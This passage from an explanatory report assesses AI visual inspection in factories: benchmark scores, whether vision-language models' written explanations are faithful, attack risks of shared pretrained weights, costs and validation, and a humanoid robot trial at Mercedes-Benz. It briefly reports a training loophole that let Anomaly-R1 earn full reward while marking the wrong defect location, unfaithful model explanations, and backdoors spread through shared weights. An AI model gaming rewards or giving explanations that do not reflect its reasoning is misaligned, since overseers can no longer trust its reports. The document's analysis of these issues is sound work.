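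The method uses the same settings for every product, but each product still gets its own memory banks and threshold. In that sense it is a narrow model with a much better pretrained network.

Roming and colleagues tested it on MVTec AD 2, which includes changes in lighting. The table gives pixel-level F1 scores on two hidden test sets that show the same scenes. SuperAD is the predecessor of SuperADD.

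| Detector | Training lighting | Mixed lighting |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4% | 8.0% |
| SuperAD | 47.8% | 43.2% |
| SuperADD | 57.4% | 54.4% |

SuperADD lost only three points under mixed lighting, where it scored 54.4%. It scored 62.6% on the public test set, but that set contains different images, so the gap between these two scores doesn't measure the effect of lighting.

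PatchCore's scores understate how well it works. Its AU-PRO, which doesn't depend on a single threshold, was 41.9% on hidden images from the same benchmark, so part of SuperADD's lead may come from a better threshold. SuperADD's gain of almost ten points over SuperAD is also hard to attribute to the newer network alone, because SuperADD changed the windows, the brightness and the selection of stored vectors at the same time.

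Scores varied widely between products. Fabric scored 88.5% under the training lighting and 86.1% under mixed lighting, while cans scored 11.6% and 0.4%. SuperADD also performs poorly on missing parts, such as an empty vial, so the logical defects that lowered scores on the Valeo component remain a problem despite broad pretraining.

### Written explanations

Unlike a heatmap, a vision-language model can describe what is wrong with a part, for example that a solder joint is burned, so Zhang and colleagues suggest asking a model to explain its prediction.

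But the model generates those reasons as further text, so unlike the distances in PatchCore's heatmap, they may not describe the computation behind the verdict. Zhang and colleagues themselves cite a study in which GPT-4's explanations fit its answers (output consistency) but did not predict its answers in similar cases (process consistency). A process-consistent model that gives a scratch as its reason for rejecting a part would accept the same part without the scratch.

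Yao and colleagues' results are indirect evidence on whether larger models fix these failures. On VisA, GPT-5 flagged 94.5% of the defective images but located only 31.0% of the defects with its boxes, so it must have mislocated or missed defects in many of the images it flagged correctly. The team saw the same pattern while training Anomaly-R1. The model could earn a full reward for answering "Yes" while marking the wrong place, so they deducted 0.2 for each defect it missed.

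An explanation that points to the wrong location may still be faithful, since the model may have reacted to that spot. The pasting test described earlier for heatmaps would check faithfulness more directly, but none of the studies described here applied it to written explanations. Multiple-choice tests can't show whether an explanation is faithful either. *RobustMAD* (2026) criticises the multiple-choice format of an earlier benchmark, MMAD, for not reflecting the open-ended questions that arise in inspection.

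How Yao and colleagues made their training texts is a further reason for doubt. They gave a large model each defective photograph with a red box around the defect and the defect's name, and told it to write out its reasoning without mentioning these hints. The texts read like an inspector's search, but the model that wrote them already had the answer. Anomaly-R1 still reached 88.8% accuracy on MVTec AD when trained with these texts, compared with 81.3% without them. Written reasoning can therefore make verdicts more accurate without being a reliable record of how the model reached them.

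A model can also give fluent reasons for poor verdicts. Baeuerle and colleagues found Gemini's comments on the ultrasound images promising because they were partly right about how the packages were built, but its verdicts were worse than useless. In the chocolate experiments, a box in the wrong place led people to reject correct verdicts, and a sentence naming the wrong solder joint could well do the same.

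### One network in many plants

Broad pretraining doesn't make a detector resistant to attack. The four-photograph detector described earlier uses a recent pretrained network, and an attack still pushed its AUROC well below chance. Zhang and colleagues expect large models to be better at spotting hidden changes, for instance by using diffusion models, but they note that the same generative abilities could make attacks more efficient.

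If hundreds of plants use the same public weights, an attacker can take their time studying them and use the same method against every plant. A particular altered photograph might work at only one plant, because the score also depends on the local memory bank. But a backdoor in the weights would reach every plant that downloads them.

On the other hand, when plants share a network, one team can find a flaw for all of them, though the repair takes work at each plant. New weights produce different feature vectors, so a plant has to rebuild its memory banks, reset its thresholds and retest every station. A company that hosts a model on its own servers can repair it for all customers at once, but this also replaces the model each customer has tested, perhaps without much warning. None of the studies described here measured how well one attack works across plants that share a network, so it is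 uncertain which effect is larger.

### Speed, cost, validation and confidentiality

| | Small network for one job | SuperADD | Vision-language model on a provider's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for set-up | Many labelled examples, or good parts only for an anomaly detector | Good parts only | A prompt and perhaps one good part |
| Computing per part | Low, under 10 milliseconds in Midea's case | Several passes through a large network | High if the model writes out its reasons |
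| Who controls updates | The plant | The plant | The provider |
| Where the photographs go | They can stay in the plant | They can stay in the plant | They leave the plant |

SuperADD's windows add up quickly. A square photograph 2,000 pixels wide shrinks to 1,250 pixels, and by the formula of Roming and colleagues it then needs

⌈(1,250 − 640) / 384⌉ + 1 = 3

windows along each side, or nine passes through the network. For a model that writes, the length of the text matters. The texts of Yao and colleagues average 208 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. On a line that makes 100,000 parts in 24 hours, a model writing that much about each part would have to produce about 240 tokens a second. Writing only about rejected parts would be far cheaper. The benchmark *M3-AD* (2026) tests small commercial versions such as GPT-5.1 Mini and Nano because factories need low cost and fast responses.

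Zhang and colleagues, one of whom works for Midea, project that the circuit-board system could replace 2,000 line workers and save 150 million yuan a year.

A general model helps least with validation, because pretraining reduces the number of defects needed for training but not for testing. By the earlier rule of 3/*n*, a plant must test about 150 defective parts for each product, and catch them all, to be 95% confident that the escape rate is below 2%. Fifty products would take 7,500 defective parts, whether the plant uses fifty narrow models or a single general one. SuperADD's results on fabric don't show how well it would work on cans, so it would be unsafe to test a few products and assume the model works on the rest. With a hosted model, the plant may have to repeat the tests whenever the provider changes it.

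Confidentiality can rule out a hosted model. Baeuerle and colleagues sent their images to Gemini through Google's cloud service, but could not publish their detailed prompts in full because the prompts described the product. A good prompt may therefore contain trade secrets. Zhang and colleagues point out, however, that a model the plant fine-tunes itself needs less of the plant's data than one trained from scratch, so there is less sensitive material to leak.

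### A 96% success rate at Mercedes-Benz

General models have a clearer advantage where the work varies. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, November 2026) introduced a Google DeepMind model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that the company evaluated it on more than 200 tasks, a range that no narrow model covers.

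Two of the test sites were Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. There, Apptronik's humanoid robot, Apollo 2, picked loose metal brackets out of a bin and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. One model tracked the task while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. The success rate was 96% in what the partners describe as a proof of concept.

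Adaptation also helped here. 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, quotes Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, as saying that a few weeks of further training greatly improved performance, and that performance dropped little on the real line. According to the article, Google had not disclosed the number of trials, the task's duration or the line's pace.

What a 4% failure rate would mean depends on what counts as one attempt. If it is a single bracket, a robot that handles 1,000 brackets in a shift fails 40 times. If each container holds ten brackets and the failures are independent, the share of containers without a mistake is

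0.96¹⁰ ≈ 66%

so a third of them would need attention. If an attempt is a whole container, only one in 25 would. A dropped bracket that someone notices costs perhaps half a minute, and 40 of those take up 20 minutes of a worker's shift. A bracket in the wrong slot is worse, because it could hold up the line or end up on the wrong car.

The 96% success rate is uncertain without the number of trials. If the robot succeeded in 96 of 100 attempts, the true failure rate could plausibly be between 1% and 10%. There is also no narrow model to compare it with. The 96% measures task completion and not safety, since a robot can put every bracket in place and still hit someone while doing it.
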